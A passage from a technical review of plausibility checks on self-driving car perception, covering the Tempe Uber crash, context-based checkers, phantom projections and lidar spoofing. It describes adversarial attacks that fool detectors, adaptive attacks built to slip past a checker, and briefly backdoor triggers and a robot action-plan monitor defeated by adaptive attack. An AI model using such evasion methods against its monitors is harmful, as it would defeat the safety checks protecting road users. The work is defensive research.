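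The simulation also assigns the changing labels to the wrong sensor. Gilpin took the events from the NTSB's preliminary report, and the passage she quotes doesn't identify which sensor produced which label. The final report, published nine months before she submitted her thesis, attributes the labels to the radar and the lidar. In the camera recordings, Herzberg becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact. The lidar data gave Herzberg's position but also produced most of the wrong labels, so the conflict that the synthesizer resolved, between an unreliable vision system and a reliable lidar, did not occur in that form at Tempe.

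A program that ranks whole subsystems could do harm in that situation, because if it discounted the lidar for its inconsistent labels, it would also lose the lidar's accurate positions. Gilpin's lidar monitor might have avoided this, since it uses the shape and movement of objects and ignores labels. But the benefit would then have come from separating the object's position from its identity, and would have owed little to ranking lidar above vision.

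The timing is also a problem. Gilpin's scenario takes place about 6 seconds before impact, with all three labels already available, but in the real data "bicycle" first appeared at 2.6 seconds. The NTSB calculated that full braking would have prevented the crash if it had begun by about 2 seconds before impact. A checker that needed all three labels would therefore have had roughly 0.6 seconds to raise an alarm and get the car to brake. A more sensitive checker could have reacted at 4.2 seconds, when the label had gone from vehicle to unknown object and back, but it would presumably have raised more false alarms on ordinary drives.

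The recommended manoeuvre is also doubtful. According to the synthesizer's explanation, the car was going too fast to stop suddenly. By the NTSB's figures, the SUV could stop from 44 mph in 2.1 seconds, so at 6 seconds it had ample time to brake. Veering could have made things worse, since Uber's plan to steer right would have taken the car towards where Herzberg was heading.

Gilpin analysed the logs after each simulated run, so the demonstration does not provide a false alarm rate. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and even a small sample of those trips would have been a more useful test than three repetitions of the crash. *Explaining Multimodal Errors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Gilpin, Penubarthi and Kagal, 2021) calls the explanations a "debugging language", which seems to fit the evidence better. In *Accountability Layers* (2023), Gilpin still treats it as an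 open question whether such a system could anticipate failures instead of explaining them afterwards.

### Altered labels in nuScenes

Gilpin also tested the system on nuScenes, a collection of driving data from Boston and Singapore. People had checked its labels carefully, so she added errors herself. She used a small version of the data with 18,538 annotations, each describing one object in one frame, and altered half the objects in each frame at random. She gave some a different label and changed the recorded size of others by a random amount, up to two standard deviations so that the new size was wrong but not absurd. She averaged the results over 10 runs.

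The first three columns of figures below are hers and add up to 100% in each row, so they appear to be shares of all annotations. The last two columns convert them into the rates that matter for a checker, assuming that exactly half the annotations were wrong.

| Setup | Correct | False positives | False negatives | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No synthesizer: every alarm counts | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% | 85.4% | 14.2% |
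| One subsystem always preferred | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% | 93.6% | 15.8% |
| Safety priority | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 96.6% | 9.6% |

Always preferring one subsystem caught more errors but raised slightly more false alarms. The safety priority improved both figures, so the synthesizer did more than lower the threshold for an alarm. But its false alarm rate is still far too high for use on the road. With 100 wrong reports in 100,000, it would raise about 97 correct alarms and 9,590 false ones, a precision of 1%.

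The detection rate probably overstates how well the system would work in practice, because random errors are easier to catch than a real detector's errors. If a program relabels a pedestrian as a traffic cone, a size check can catch the mistake because the pedestrian is too tall. A real detector is more likely to confuse things of similar size and shape, such as a van and a small truck, where a size check helps much less. Gilpin wanted to use the errors of existing detectors but couldn't find a pre-trained model for the nuScenes challenges.

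Some of the random changes to size must have been close to zero, and missing an error of a few centimetres is not a failure. Gilpin notes that with much larger changes, both kinds of mistake almost disappear. The score therefore depends partly on how much noise she chose to add, so it would be hard to compare with a result from another test.

The test contains no missing objects, no objects that weren't really there, and nothing like the changing labels at Tempe. Gilpin altered only single frames, because errors lasting through a whole clip would have required careful tracking of each object. So the 93.5% doesn't measure how well the system detects the kind of error it was meant to catch in the simulated crash.

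### Ignoring a real pedestrian

One of Gilpin's examples shows what can go wrong after a correct alarm. The original data contain an adult pedestrian to the car's right. With the correct label, the system found the report reasonable and described the person as "somewhat close". When Gilpin changed the label to "traffic cone", the system correctly found that the object was too tall to be a cone, but its explanation ended with "Ignoring objects detected to the right", which included the pedestrian.

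The object was still a person. Its height is a reason to doubt the label "cone", but not to doubt that something is there. If anything, it suggests that the object may be more important than a cone. Taken literally, the output would also remove everything else on the car's right. In a second example, Gilpin relabelled a car as a pedestrian, and the system found it too wide and too deep to be one and again ignored objects to the right.

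In the nuScenes test this counts as a success, because the system flagged an altered annotation. The score measures only whether the alarm was right, not what the car would do next. The safety priority could make the problem worse because, in Gilpin's description of the results, it gives threatening objects a higher priority for being classed as erroneous. A planner that ignored whatever the system flagged would then be quickest to ignore objects that are large, moving and close.

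Elsewhere in the thesis, Gilpin states a better principle than this output reflects. She says that a confused vision system should be discounted but not disregarded, because it can detect an object correctly even when its labels are wrong. A planner could follow that principle by storing an object's existence, position and label separately. When a label fails the check, the planner would replace it with "unknown object", keep the position and movement, and allow for the most vulnerable thing the object could be. The vehicle would sometimes slow unnecessarily for real traffic cones.

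Uber's software made much the same mistake as the example output. A change in Herzberg's label was good evidence that the labels were unreliable, but the software responded by discarding the record of her positions, which was reliable. It kept her in the scene but treated her as a new, stationary object, so it lost the evidence that she was walking into the car's path. Gilpin mentions that many manufacturers have their cars ignore objects with low confidence scores to avoid constant stopping and starting. Ignoring those objects carries a similar risk.

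### What would have helped at Tempe

Several fairly ordinary changes would have addressed the failures in the NTSB's timeline, and Uber made most of them before it resumed testing in December 2018. Its updated software kept an object's history when the label changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when that would only make a collision less severe. It reported no rise in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph. It also put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away for several seconds.

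Uber then ran a simulation of the crash with its software from September 2018. The simulated car labelled Herzberg a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time. This is the company's own result, and it doesn't show which change mattered most because the software had changed in several ways. Keeping her position history seems a strong candidate, because a straight line through her early positions leads close to the point of impact.

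Discarding the history was consistent with standard practice. *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (2021) explains that standard tracking programs match objects between frames only within the same class, because they are built on the assumption that the detector makes no mistakes. The paper proposes a monitor that loosens the class requirement, so that a "vehicle" in one frame can be matched to a "bicycle" in the next. This requires no knowledge of what vehicles or bicycles are like.

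Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking might also have prevented the crash. Uber's system switched it off during self-driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. It would have provided a check from separate software, without needing explanations or a commonsense database.

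Uber's fixes address a failure that engineers already understood, whereas a general plausibility check might have raised an alarm before anyone had thought of it. Such a check would look for impossible combinations, such as an object that changes from a vehicle to a bicycle and back, or one that has moved 3 metres but is treated as standing still. An alarm in earlier test drives could have led engineers to the discarded history without a crash. In the car itself, an alarm would have helped only if the planner had responded by slowing down or restoring the history. Uber had so little confidence in its emergency alarms that it delayed acting on them, and it might well have done the same with alarms from a plausibility check.

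The check would also have needed better background knowledge than Uber's designers had built in. Signs on the median told pedestrians not to cross there, and the nearest crosswalk was 380 feet away. A checker using the map and traffic rules could have rated "pedestrian" the least plausible label, although it was the correct one. Uber's safety drivers told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing in such places.

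## Checking which objects belong together in a scene

The things around an object are also evidence of whether its label is right. Fire hydrants stand beside roads and forks lie next to plates, while a toothbrush beside a bus is possible but odd. Gilpin wrote her rules by hand, but a neural network can learn which things go together from photographs labelled by people. A group at the University of California, Riverside, built two checkers on this principle in 2020 and 2021, and later designed an attack that gets past the first.

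The group's standard example is a stop sign at a junction. Earlier experiments showed that stickers or graffiti can make a detector label such a sign as a speed-limit sign. Speed-limit signs also stand beside roads, but they seldom appear with the stop line, zebra crossing and street nameplate in the same picture.

### A context profile for each region

In 2020, Li, Zhu and colleagues, in *Connecting the Dots*, described a checker that works on top of Faster R-CNN, a widely used object detector. Faster R-CNN first proposes regions of the picture that might contain an object, then labels each region or marks it as background. The checker adds information about how the regions relate to one another. It uses four kinds of context:

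- Several regions often cover the same object, and their labels should agree.
- Objects that appear together tend to have typical relative positions and sizes.
- Objects go with certain backgrounds.
- Objects also go with certain scenes as a whole.

The checker combines these in a "context profile", which is a list of numbers for each region:

*x* = [*r*, *u*₁, *u*₂, *g*₁, *g*₂]

Here *r* describes what the region looks like. The other four parts come from a network that revises this description, once by comparing the region with other regions and once by comparing it with the whole scene. For each comparison, *u* measures how much of the original description the network kept, and *g* measures how relevant that description was to the new information. During training, the group randomly blanked out parts of the visual description so that the network had to rely more on the surroundings.

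To decide whether a profile is normal, the checker uses autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into fewer numbers and then tries to rebuild the original. It does this well for inputs like those it was trained on and badly for others. The group trained a separate autoencoder for each class of object, using only profiles from unaltered pictures, and one more for the background. At the junction, the check would go as follows:

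1. The detector labels the altered stop sign "speed-limit sign".
2. The checker computes the region's context profile, which reflects the stop line, the crossing and the nameplate.
3. Because of the label, the profile goes to the autoencoder for speed-limit signs.
4. That autoencoder has seen few such profiles and rebuilds this one badly. The gap between the original and the rebuilt version, called the reconstruction error, is above the threshold, so the checker raises an alarm.

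An engineer can adjust the threshold to trade missed attacks against false alarms. The checker also needs no attack examples for training, so it isn't tied to any one way of altering an image.

### Results on altered stop signs

The group tested the checker on PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, two public collections of everyday photographs. VOC pictures contain 2.3 objects on average and COCO pictures 7.7. The attacks were designed to make the detector mislabel an object, miss one, or report one that wasn't there. Some added faint digital noise, and others imitated stickers, which the group added by computer instead of printing.

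The main measure was the AUC, the chance that the checker scores a randomly chosen attacked region as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5. On COCO, the checker scored between 0.886 and 0.989, depending on the attack. Feature Squeezing, an older method that simplifies and smooths a picture to see whether the labels change, scored between 0.54 and 0.70.

A checker with a high AUC can still have a poor detection rate when false alarms have to be rare. Li and colleagues therefore also report how many of 1,000 altered stop signs the checker caught at fixed false alarm rates. The last column below applies their figures to the earlier example of 100 wrong reports in 100,000.

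| False alarm rate | Detection rate, full profile | Detection rate, visual description only | Precision of the full profile in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 54% | 33% | 35% |
| 1% | 74% | 64% | 7% |
| 10% | 93% | 91% | 0.9% |

At the strictest setting, about one alarm in three would be right, compared with about one in 250 for Gilpin's rules. That is a large improvement, though the comparison is rough because the tests were so different. But at that setting the checker would miss almost half of the altered signs.

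The false alarm rate is also per region, and a detector proposes hundreds of regions in each picture. If 100 of them cover real objects and errors are independent, a rate of 0.1% means a false alarm in about one in ten clean pictures. Errors on overlapping regions are surely not independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but a car's camera takes many pictures a second, so false alarms could still be frequent.

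It is hard to tell how much of this success comes from context. A version of the checker that used only the visual description *r* (third column) did almost as well at looser settings. Li and colleagues point out that *r* already contains some context, because deep networks draw on a wide area around each region. Even so, the checker may often flag an altered stop sign because it doesn't look like a typical member of its new class, with little help from the zebra crossing. The test also didn't reproduce the standard example exactly. COCO has a category for stop signs but none for speed-limit signs, so the detector must have mistaken the stop signs for other things.

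Rare objects are a problem for any checker that learns this way. On COCO, the group trained autoencoders for only 11 of the 80 categories because some of the others had too few examples. A road checker would have the same difficulty with motorised wheelchairs.

The checker can also flag the wrong object. In one picture, an attack made the detector label a horse as a bird. This changed the context of a nearby person, so the checker flagged the person, whose label was correct. Li and colleagues say this rarely happens, but it would matter on a road if a planner discounted whatever the checker flagged.

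### Turning the scene into a sentence

The 2020 checker uses numbers from inside Faster R-CNN, so it doesn't work with other kinds of detector and needs retraining whenever its own detector changes. In 2021, Yin, Li and colleagues avoided both problems in *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* by checking only the detector's final list of objects. They divide the picture into a three-by-three grid and turn each object into a "word" made of its grid cell and its label. One of their examples has an elephant in cell 5, a car in cell 7, and a car and a truck in cell 8, which makes a four-word sentence. With COCO's 80 categories, this artificial language has 720 possible words.

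The group then trained a version of BERT, a language model that learns by predicting blanked-out words, on sentences from correctly labelled pictures. To check a new picture, the program blanks out each word in turn and records the model's confidence in the original word. The lowest of these scores becomes the picture's score. If the detector reports a bus and a toothbrush, for example, the model might rate a traffic signal as more likely to appear with the bus and a cup as more likely to appear with the toothbrush, so the picture gets a low score.

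The only information this language model has about a bus is which other objects tend to appear with one, and in which parts of a picture. It was not trained on ordinary text.

The table gives AUC scores from the 2021 paper, all for attacks on Faster R-CNN. That paper judged whole pictures instead of regions.

| Checker | Pictures | Wrong label | Hidden object | Invented object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
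| Context profiles (2020) | VOC | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Scene as a sentence (2021) | VOC | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Scene as a sentence (2021) | COCO | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Feature Squeezing | VOC | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The sentence checker did somewhat worse than the older one on wrong labels and much worse on hidden objects. But it worked about equally well with YOLO, a detector with a different design, without retraining. The grid also helped, since the AUC for wrong labels on VOC fell from 0.88 to 0.83 when the group used only labels, without positions.

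The sentence checker also caught some attacks that the older checker missed, including a peacock labelled as a boat and a horse labelled as a dining table. Yin and colleagues suspect that the older checker relied too heavily on the objects' appearance. The sentence checker has no context to use when a picture contains only one object, so the group left those pictures out.

The checker can't detect a false label that fits the scene, such as a bus labelled as a car. Yin and colleagues argue that such errors are likely to do less harm, since a self-driving car that mistakes a bus for a car is still unlikely to hit it. That seems right for buses and cars, but it isn't true in general. A red light and a green light fit equally well above a junction, and confusing them could kill someone.

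### An attack on the detector and the checker together

Both papers assumed an attacker who knew everything about the detector but made no attempt to get past the checker. Later in 2021, in *ADC*, Yin, Li and colleagues also attacked the context-profile checker, using an adaptive attack optimised both to fool the detector and to keep the context profiles normal. They set the checker's threshold so that it flagged 10% of clean pictures.

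On VOC, ordinary mislabelling attacks fooled the detector 97.0% of the time, and 19.9% of the successful ones passed the check. The adaptive attacks fooled the detector slightly less often, 88.6% of the time, but 90.5% of those passed. Multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts that succeeded completely, which rose from about 19% to 80%. The other attacks show a similar pattern:

| Pictures and aim | Ordinary: fooled detector | Ordinary: passed check | Ordinary: overall | Adaptive: fooled detector | Adaptive: passed check | Adaptive: overall |
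|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, wrong label | 97.0% | 19.9% | 19% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 80% |
| VOC, hidden object | 98.6% | 30.1% | 30% | 98.6% | 87.2% | 86% |
| VOC, invented object | 90.5% | 43.6% | 39% | 68.2% | 96.4% | 66% |
| COCO, wrong label | 93.1% | 11.9% | 11% | 86.9% | 83.7% | 73% |
| COCO, hidden object | 97.3% | 11.2% | 11% | 90.8% | 75.5% | 69% |
| COCO, invented object | 78.1% | 19.4% | 15% | 66.4% | 86.1% | 57% |

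The checker had become useless against mislabelling on VOC, where it flagged 9.5% of the successful adaptive attacks and 10% of clean pictures. Also on VOC, it flagged only 3.6% of the attacks that invented objects, so an alarm was slight evidence that a picture was clean. The checker kept some value on COCO, where it flagged 16% of the mislabelling attacks and 24% of the hiding attacks. A car would need a stricter threshold, which would let even more attacks through.

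Keeping the checker's parameters and training images secret didn't help. An attacker who knew only the checker's general design still succeeded 81% of the time on VOC.

In one of the paper's examples, the attack got past the check by making the detector report a car as a television and part of the car park as a table. Televisions and tables often appear together, so the false reports supported each other. In another example, the attack made the detector report a car as a bicycle with a person on top of it. The checker had only the picture to go on, and the attack had changed its whole context. A self-driving car also has a map and a record of where it has been. Either would make a television and a table in a car park look very strange, and both are harder to falsify by altering the picture.

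These digital attacks could alter every pixel, which would normally require access to the camera's data. Someone with a sticker can change only one object. When the group limited the changes to the target's region, overall success on VOC fell from 80% to 59% for wrong labels and from 66% to 33% for invented objects. These lower figures can't be compared fairly with those for the ordinary attacks in the table, which could alter the whole picture. Even the restricted changes were digital noise, which is easier to control than a sticker in changing light.

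### Crowded scenes and hidden objects

On COCO, the adaptive attack tended to succeed less often when the picture contained more objects. Yin and colleagues think this is because the attack has to keep more objects consistent with the false one. If they are right, a context check should be more useful on a busy city street than on an empty road, where a single sign may be the only object in view.

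Unlike the other two aims, hiding an object breaks few context rules. A junction is as normal without a pedestrian as with one. When the group limited the attack to the target's own region, overall success at hiding objects fell only from 86% to 79%, far less than for the other aims, so hiding didn't depend much on adjusting the rest of the picture.

Crowded scenes don't help this check and may make it less accurate. The sentence checker's AUC for hidden objects was 0.74 on VOC but only 0.55 on COCO, hardly better than guessing. Yin and colleagues explain that when a picture contains many objects, removing one usually leaves a scene that still makes sense. The older checker scored above 0.95 on ordinary hiding attacks, but its visual description alone did nearly as well, so it was probably detecting traces of the attack in the hidden region rather than the object's absence from the scene.

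An attacker who wants a car to drive through a junction would then do better to hide the stop sign than to turn it into a speed-limit sign, because many junctions have no stop sign. A checker could catch the omission if a map recorded the sign, but it could seldom do so from a picture alone.

### Later checks and attacks

An attacker may not need to test an attack on the target system first, which matters because one way to detect attackers is to notice their repeated attempts. In *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors*, Cai and Rane (2022) planned sets of false labels that fit together and did not test them on the target system before attacking. Against a context-aware defence, these attacks fooled the system significantly more often than attacks that ignored context.

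Other researchers have looked for consistency between two programs instead of between objects. In Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, the checker compares an object detector, which draws boxes, with a segmentation network, which outlines each object's exact shape. A box and an outline match if they overlap enough and have the same label. If the detector reports *D* objects, the segmentation network reports *S* and *M* of them match, the consistency score is

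*C* = 2*M* / (*D* + *S*).

A low score triggers the alarm. On 1,000 driving pictures, all 30 pairs of networks had an AUC above 0.85, and the best reached 0.999. The check worked even when an attack on one network also disrupted the other, because the two then tended to make different mistakes. But each attack targeted only one network, so the 0.999 applies to ordinary attacks, as do the first figures for context profiles. An adaptive attacker would try to make both networks report the same false object.

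*Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) studies robots that reason in text before they act, and tests a check on whether a robot's actions match its plan. Against a simple attack that swapped one object for another in the text, the check had an AUC of 0.996 and caught every case at a 10% false alarm rate. Against an adaptive attack, the AUC was 0.493 and the detection rate was 6.7%. A stronger adaptive attack lowered the AUC to 0.259, which means the check generally gave the attacked cases lower suspicion scores than the clean ones. The robots and the check have little in common with the Riverside work, but the adaptive attack had much the same effect.

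Combining several kinds of evidence makes an attack harder. *PhySense* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) checks an object's size, surface texture and behaviour, and how other road users interact with it. It includes interactions because a mislabelled vehicle still affects the traffic around it. For instance, the car behind keeps its distance. PhySense detected over 99% of misclassifications in three collections of driving data, with false alarm rates of about 5% on two of them and near zero on the third. It suggested the correct label in about 98% of cases, compared with 89% without interactions and 70% without size. Most of its mistakes were between cars and trucks, which look and behave alike. The team also tested it against adaptive attackers and describes it as more resilient but "not bulletproof".

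### Detectors already rely on context

Detectors also learn from context, so a context check adds less than it might seem to. *ContextShift* (2026) moved objects onto other backgrounds and found that detectors depend on how well an object fits its surroundings. *Out-of-the-box* (2025) found that detectors use cues outside the box they draw around an object, so an attack can work by changing only the surroundings.

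If a detector is less likely to recognise a cow on a motorway than in a field, a context check has the same bias. The detector may miss the cow, and if it does report one, the checker may flag it as implausible. Both programs are then least reliable on real objects that are out of place. The 2020 checker is especially prone to this problem because it takes its descriptions of the regions from the detector.

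Models that handle both images and text have the same weakness. *ORIC* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four of them could tell if certain objects were in a picture. The models had F1 scores between 96 and 100 out of 100 when the objects that were present suited the scene and the absent ones didn't. Their scores fell to around 60 when they were asked about other objects in the same pictures, either present ones that seemed out of place or absent ones that would have fitted in. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, overlooked a train in an office and reported a ball that wasn't there on a baseball field. This first test had only 50 pairs of questions, and GPT-5 scored 79 on a larger one with 2,000 questions. Newer models may well do better, and training one of the models on 600 examples of this kind improved its results.

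Too little dependence on context can also be a warning sign. Someone who tampers with a detector's training can plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that a particular trigger object sets off. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) found that a detector's confidence in such a trigger stays high whatever the scene, while its confidence in ordinary objects varies with their surroundings. The defence uses this difference to flag triggers, and can catch one that fits the scene, which a check on whether objects belong together would miss. But it relies on a side effect of backdoors, so it wouldn't help with ordinary detection errors.

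### Trash bins in permitted places

A scene can mislead a self-driving system even when no object in it has been altered. *Natural Adversaries* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents TrashFuzz, a testing program that places ordinary bins, benches, trees and hydrants beside a simulated road and searches for arrangements that lead the system to break traffic laws. Every arrangement must follow 12 placement rules based on official guidance in Singapore and advice from three waste companies. For example, trees must be at least 3 metres from a lamp post, and bins must be half a metre apart and leave the road and footpath clear.

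Sun and colleagues tested Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. It broke 15 of the 24 Chinese traffic laws they could test in simulation. Apollo misinterpreted normal camera images and lidar data. It mistook bins for pedestrians or bicycles and waited for them to move. It could also identify two bins close together as a vehicle, and a bin next to a bench as one unknown object.

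The most dangerous errors involved traffic lights. Certain arrangements overloaded the part of Apollo that detects their color, which then output the same color whatever the light was showing. In some runs it output red or yellow and the car never set off, but in others it output green, so the car could drive through a red light.

The 15 violations can't all be attributed to the bins, because Apollo sometimes broke the law on an empty roadside as well. Sun and colleagues identified 82 specific ways to break the laws. Apollo committed an average of 7 with no added objects, about 13 with one object and about 20 with seven. Most of the violations in the study were hesitation or failure to move. The team used Apollo 7.0, the latest version that ran reliably with their simulator, and newer versions may behave differently.

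The study doesn't estimate how often such arrangements occur on real streets. TrashFuzz searched for harmful ones deliberately, and only 1.6% of random arrangements of seven objects followed all the rules. But people put bins out every week on many streets in a city, and this kind of failure, unlike the attack on context profiles, doesn't require an attacker.

### What a context check could flag

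A checker that examined the real street would find nothing wrong, because every bin and tree is somewhere it is allowed to be. The 12 rules are themselves a kind of plausibility check, and all of TrashFuzz's scenes pass it by design. If a checker flagged unusual arrangements of bins anyway, most of its alarms would probably be about harmless streets.

A checker normally receives the reported scene rather than the real one, so a bin mislabeled as a pedestrian appears to it as a pedestrian. The reported scene is just as ordinary, since pedestrians often stand at the roadside near a junction. In a small additional test, Autoware, another driving system, sometimes mistook a mailbox for a pedestrian. Gilpin's rules would reject a mailbox crossing the street, but they give no grounds for rejecting one labeled "pedestrian", and neither does a model of which objects appear together.

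Two bins reported as a vehicle might be easier to catch. If a map showed that the "vehicle" was on a footpath, a checker could flag it, though it would also flag cars that really were parked there. A size check like Gilpin's could miss a bin reported as a child. The traffic-light errors are harder to catch with commonsense knowledge, because both red and green are plausible at any junction with lights. A simpler test, such as an alarm when the traffic-light software falls behind or stops responding to new images, might work better.

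*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots and other machines that act in the world, notes that safety checks on a robot's actions can't prevent an attack that stays within the limits they enforce. A robot can keep to its limits on force and speed and still carry a cup to a place an attacker has chosen. A context check likewise limits which objects may appear together, so any false report within those limits will pass. Learning the limits more precisely would exclude some false reports, but it can't exclude a false report of a pedestrian at a kerb or a green light at a junction without also excluding true reports of the same things.

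An alarm wouldn't necessarily have fixed Apollo's more common errors either. A car that has mistaken a bin for a pedestrian and is waiting for it to cross has already stopped, so extra caution wouldn't help. To get moving again, the system would have to reject the pedestrian detection, and that would require much stronger evidence than an unusual combination of objects.

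## Projected images and faked laser returns

Unlike a real pedestrian, a picture of one projected onto the road doesn't rise above the surface, reflect light as a body would or block whatever is behind it. A checker can use these physical differences as a reason to doubt a detection, without relying on where pedestrians usually are. Two checkers from 2020 look for such differences, GhostBusters in camera images and Shadow-Catcher in lidar data.

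### Phantom pedestrians and stop signs

Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, tested how driver-assistance systems react to phantoms, their term for flat images of people or road signs. They tested the Mobileye 630, a camera unit that warns the driver but doesn't control the car, and two versions of the Tesla Model X. On a closed road, a Tesla travelling at 18 mph braked to 14 mph after detecting a projected pedestrian. In another test, the Tesla stopped in the middle of the road after a stop sign appeared for half a second in a video advertisement on a screen. The Mobileye issued false notices about a projected sign. The team's first report, also called *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), adds that phantoms could make the Tesla steer into the lane of oncoming traffic.

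The projected images can be so brief that a driver could easily miss them. According to Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020), an image shown for 0.42 seconds reliably fooled the Tesla, and one shown for an eighth of a second fooled the Mobileye.

The Tesla braked even though its radar and ultrasonic sensors had no solid pedestrian to detect. The team thinks this is because such systems rely on the camera to avoid potentially fatal mistakes, such as failing to detect a pedestrian. That policy is defensible, but it means that fooling the camera can be enough to stop the car.

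### Why the detectors accepted the phantoms

Unlike the altered signs in the previous section, a phantom stop sign has the usual shape, colours and lettering. A person looking at the camera image would also call it a stop sign, so the detector is right about what the image shows. The error is in treating it as a real road sign, as the Tesla that kept stopping at a billboard did. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) similarly says that phantoms exploit what a model is meant to do rather than a flaw in it.

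Nassi and colleagues attribute the problem to training. Detectors learn from pictures of real objects, with no projections labelled as fake, so they learn to match outlines and colours and never have to learn to tell a sign from an image of one.

### GhostBusters

When a detector reports a road sign, GhostBusters prepares four versions of the image and gives each to a small neural network:

- **Context:** the area around the sign, with the sign itself blanked out. The network estimates whether a sign would make sense there.
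- **Surface:** a close crop of the sign in colour. Bricks or leaves showing through suggest a projection.
- **Light:** the same crop reduced to the brightness of each pixel. Paint reflects light differently from a projected image.
- **Depth:** the apparent movement of each part of the scene between two video frames. As the car moves, a sign on a post shifts against its background, while a sign projected onto a wall shifts with the wall.

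A fifth network combines the outputs of an inner layer from each of the other four. These outputs carry more detail than a label of "real" or "fake". The whole checker takes about 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a graphics card.

The team filmed real signs while driving through a city at night, then drove past projected ones. Their patent application, *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms* (2023), describes 40 kinds of sign projected onto nine surfaces. These drives produced 20,432 training images and 5,108 test images, and the test set included some surfaces absent from the training set. The team trained the context network on a separate set of 20,658 road images, some with a sign behind the blanked-out centre and some without.

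The application also gives the detection rate for each combination of networks when the threshold is strict enough to avoid any false alarm on the test set:

| Networks | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Light | 1.7% |
| Context | 4.9% |
| Depth | 15.0% |
| Surface | 79.6% |
| Surface and light | 0% |
| Light and depth | 98.5% |
| Context and surface | 98.6% |
| Surface, light and depth | 99.3% |
| All four | 99.4% |
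| A single network trained on the whole task | 90.6% |

The source misprints the figure for light as "0.0.17", so the value given here is a likely reading. The team has also published a figure of 97.6% for the single network, which would make the advantage of using four much smaller.

Light and depth are weak alone but very good together, plausibly because a few real signs have odd lighting and a few others show little depth, but hardly any have both problems. Surface and light together caught 0%, although surface alone caught 79.6%. One real sign with a very high score could cause this, because the threshold has to be above the scores of all the real signs.

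Of the four tests, context is the one that uses knowledge of where signs belong. Adding it to the three physical tests barely raised the combined rate, from 99.3% to 99.4%, but it was useful when only the surface network was available.

### What zero false alarms means

The team chose the threshold to give zero false alarms, so that result alone is weak evidence of how the checker would perform on new signs. If a checker raises no false alarms on *n* independent real signs, a standard rule of thumb puts the 95% upper confidence limit on its false alarm rate at about 3/*n*. The same limit applies if the threshold is set just above the highest score among those signs.

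The 5,108 test images include both phantoms and real signs. If half are real, the upper limit on the false alarm rate is 3/2,554, or about 0.12%. At that rate, the running example of 100 wrong reports in 100,000 would produce 99 correct alarms and about 117 false ones, a precision of 46%. This is good compared with the earlier checkers, but phantoms are surely much rarer than one report in a thousand. If one sign in a million were a phantom, the same rate would produce nearly 1,200 false alarms for each phantom.

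The true limit is probably even higher, because the test images are video frames and many of them must show the same sign. All the real signs were also filmed at night, and all the phantoms were projected signs, so the 99.4% doesn't apply to the screen that stopped the Tesla or the pedestrian that made it brake.

The team also tried eight standard methods of altering the images, using full knowledge of the networks. Under these attacks, the combined checker was on average more than 50% more accurate than any one of its networks. An attacker with a projector has less control over the image than in these tests, because headlights and the surface change it. *PHANTOM* (2025) made phantoms without a projector, using flat pictures that look three-dimensional from an approaching car. The pictures fooled several camera detectors in simulation. If someone painted one on a road, the light network would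 probably detect nothing unusual, and the checker would depend heavily on the depth network to catch it.

### The gap behind a solid object

A projected picture has no effect on lidar, but an attacker can send the sensor false laser echoes, which it records as points on an object that isn't there. *Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who can fake up to 200 points, about as many as a real pedestrian produces on average in KITTI, a public driving dataset.

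A solid object stops the laser pulses that hit it, so the lidar records nothing from the ground directly behind. Hau and colleagues call this gap a 3D shadow. A ghost object stops no pulses, and although each faked echo replaces one real measurement, many others still arrive from the ground behind the ghost. Shadow-Catcher tests for the gap as follows:

1. It takes the box that the detector has drawn around an object and extends lines from the lidar past the box's outer corners. These mark the sides of the expected shadow.
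2. It calculates the shadow's length as *l* = *d* × *h* / (*H* − *h*), where *d* is the distance to the far side of the object, *h* is the object's height and *H* is the height of the lidar. With the lidar at 2 metres, an object 1.5 metres tall whose far side is 6 metres away should cast a shadow 18 metres long.
3. It collects any points in that area up to 0.2 metres above the ground. The low limit excludes branches and other overhanging things.
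4. It gives each point a weight, which is highest just behind the object and along the middle of the shadow. Points near the edges count for less, because a slightly oversized box can put real ground there.
5. It computes an anomaly score, (*w* − *m*) / (1 − *m*), where *w* is the average weight and *m* is the lowest weight a point can have. A score above 0.2 raises an alarm.

To test the checker, Hau and colleagues added ghost cars, pedestrians and cyclists to 600 KITTI scenes, 5 to 8 metres ahead of the car. The checker detected 94% of the ghosts, with a false alarm rate of 6.9% and an overall accuracy of 94%. In the running example, precision would be about 1.3%. Each object took 3 to 21 milliseconds to check on a desktop computer. Real objects were at the faster end of that range, but checking 20 of them in turn would still take roughly a tenth of a second, which is all the time available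 at ten scans a second.

These results are probably optimistic. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) reproduced the method and got weaker results. It points out that the original work tuned its settings on the test data and used KITTI's hand-checked boxes, which are more accurate than the boxes a detector produces.

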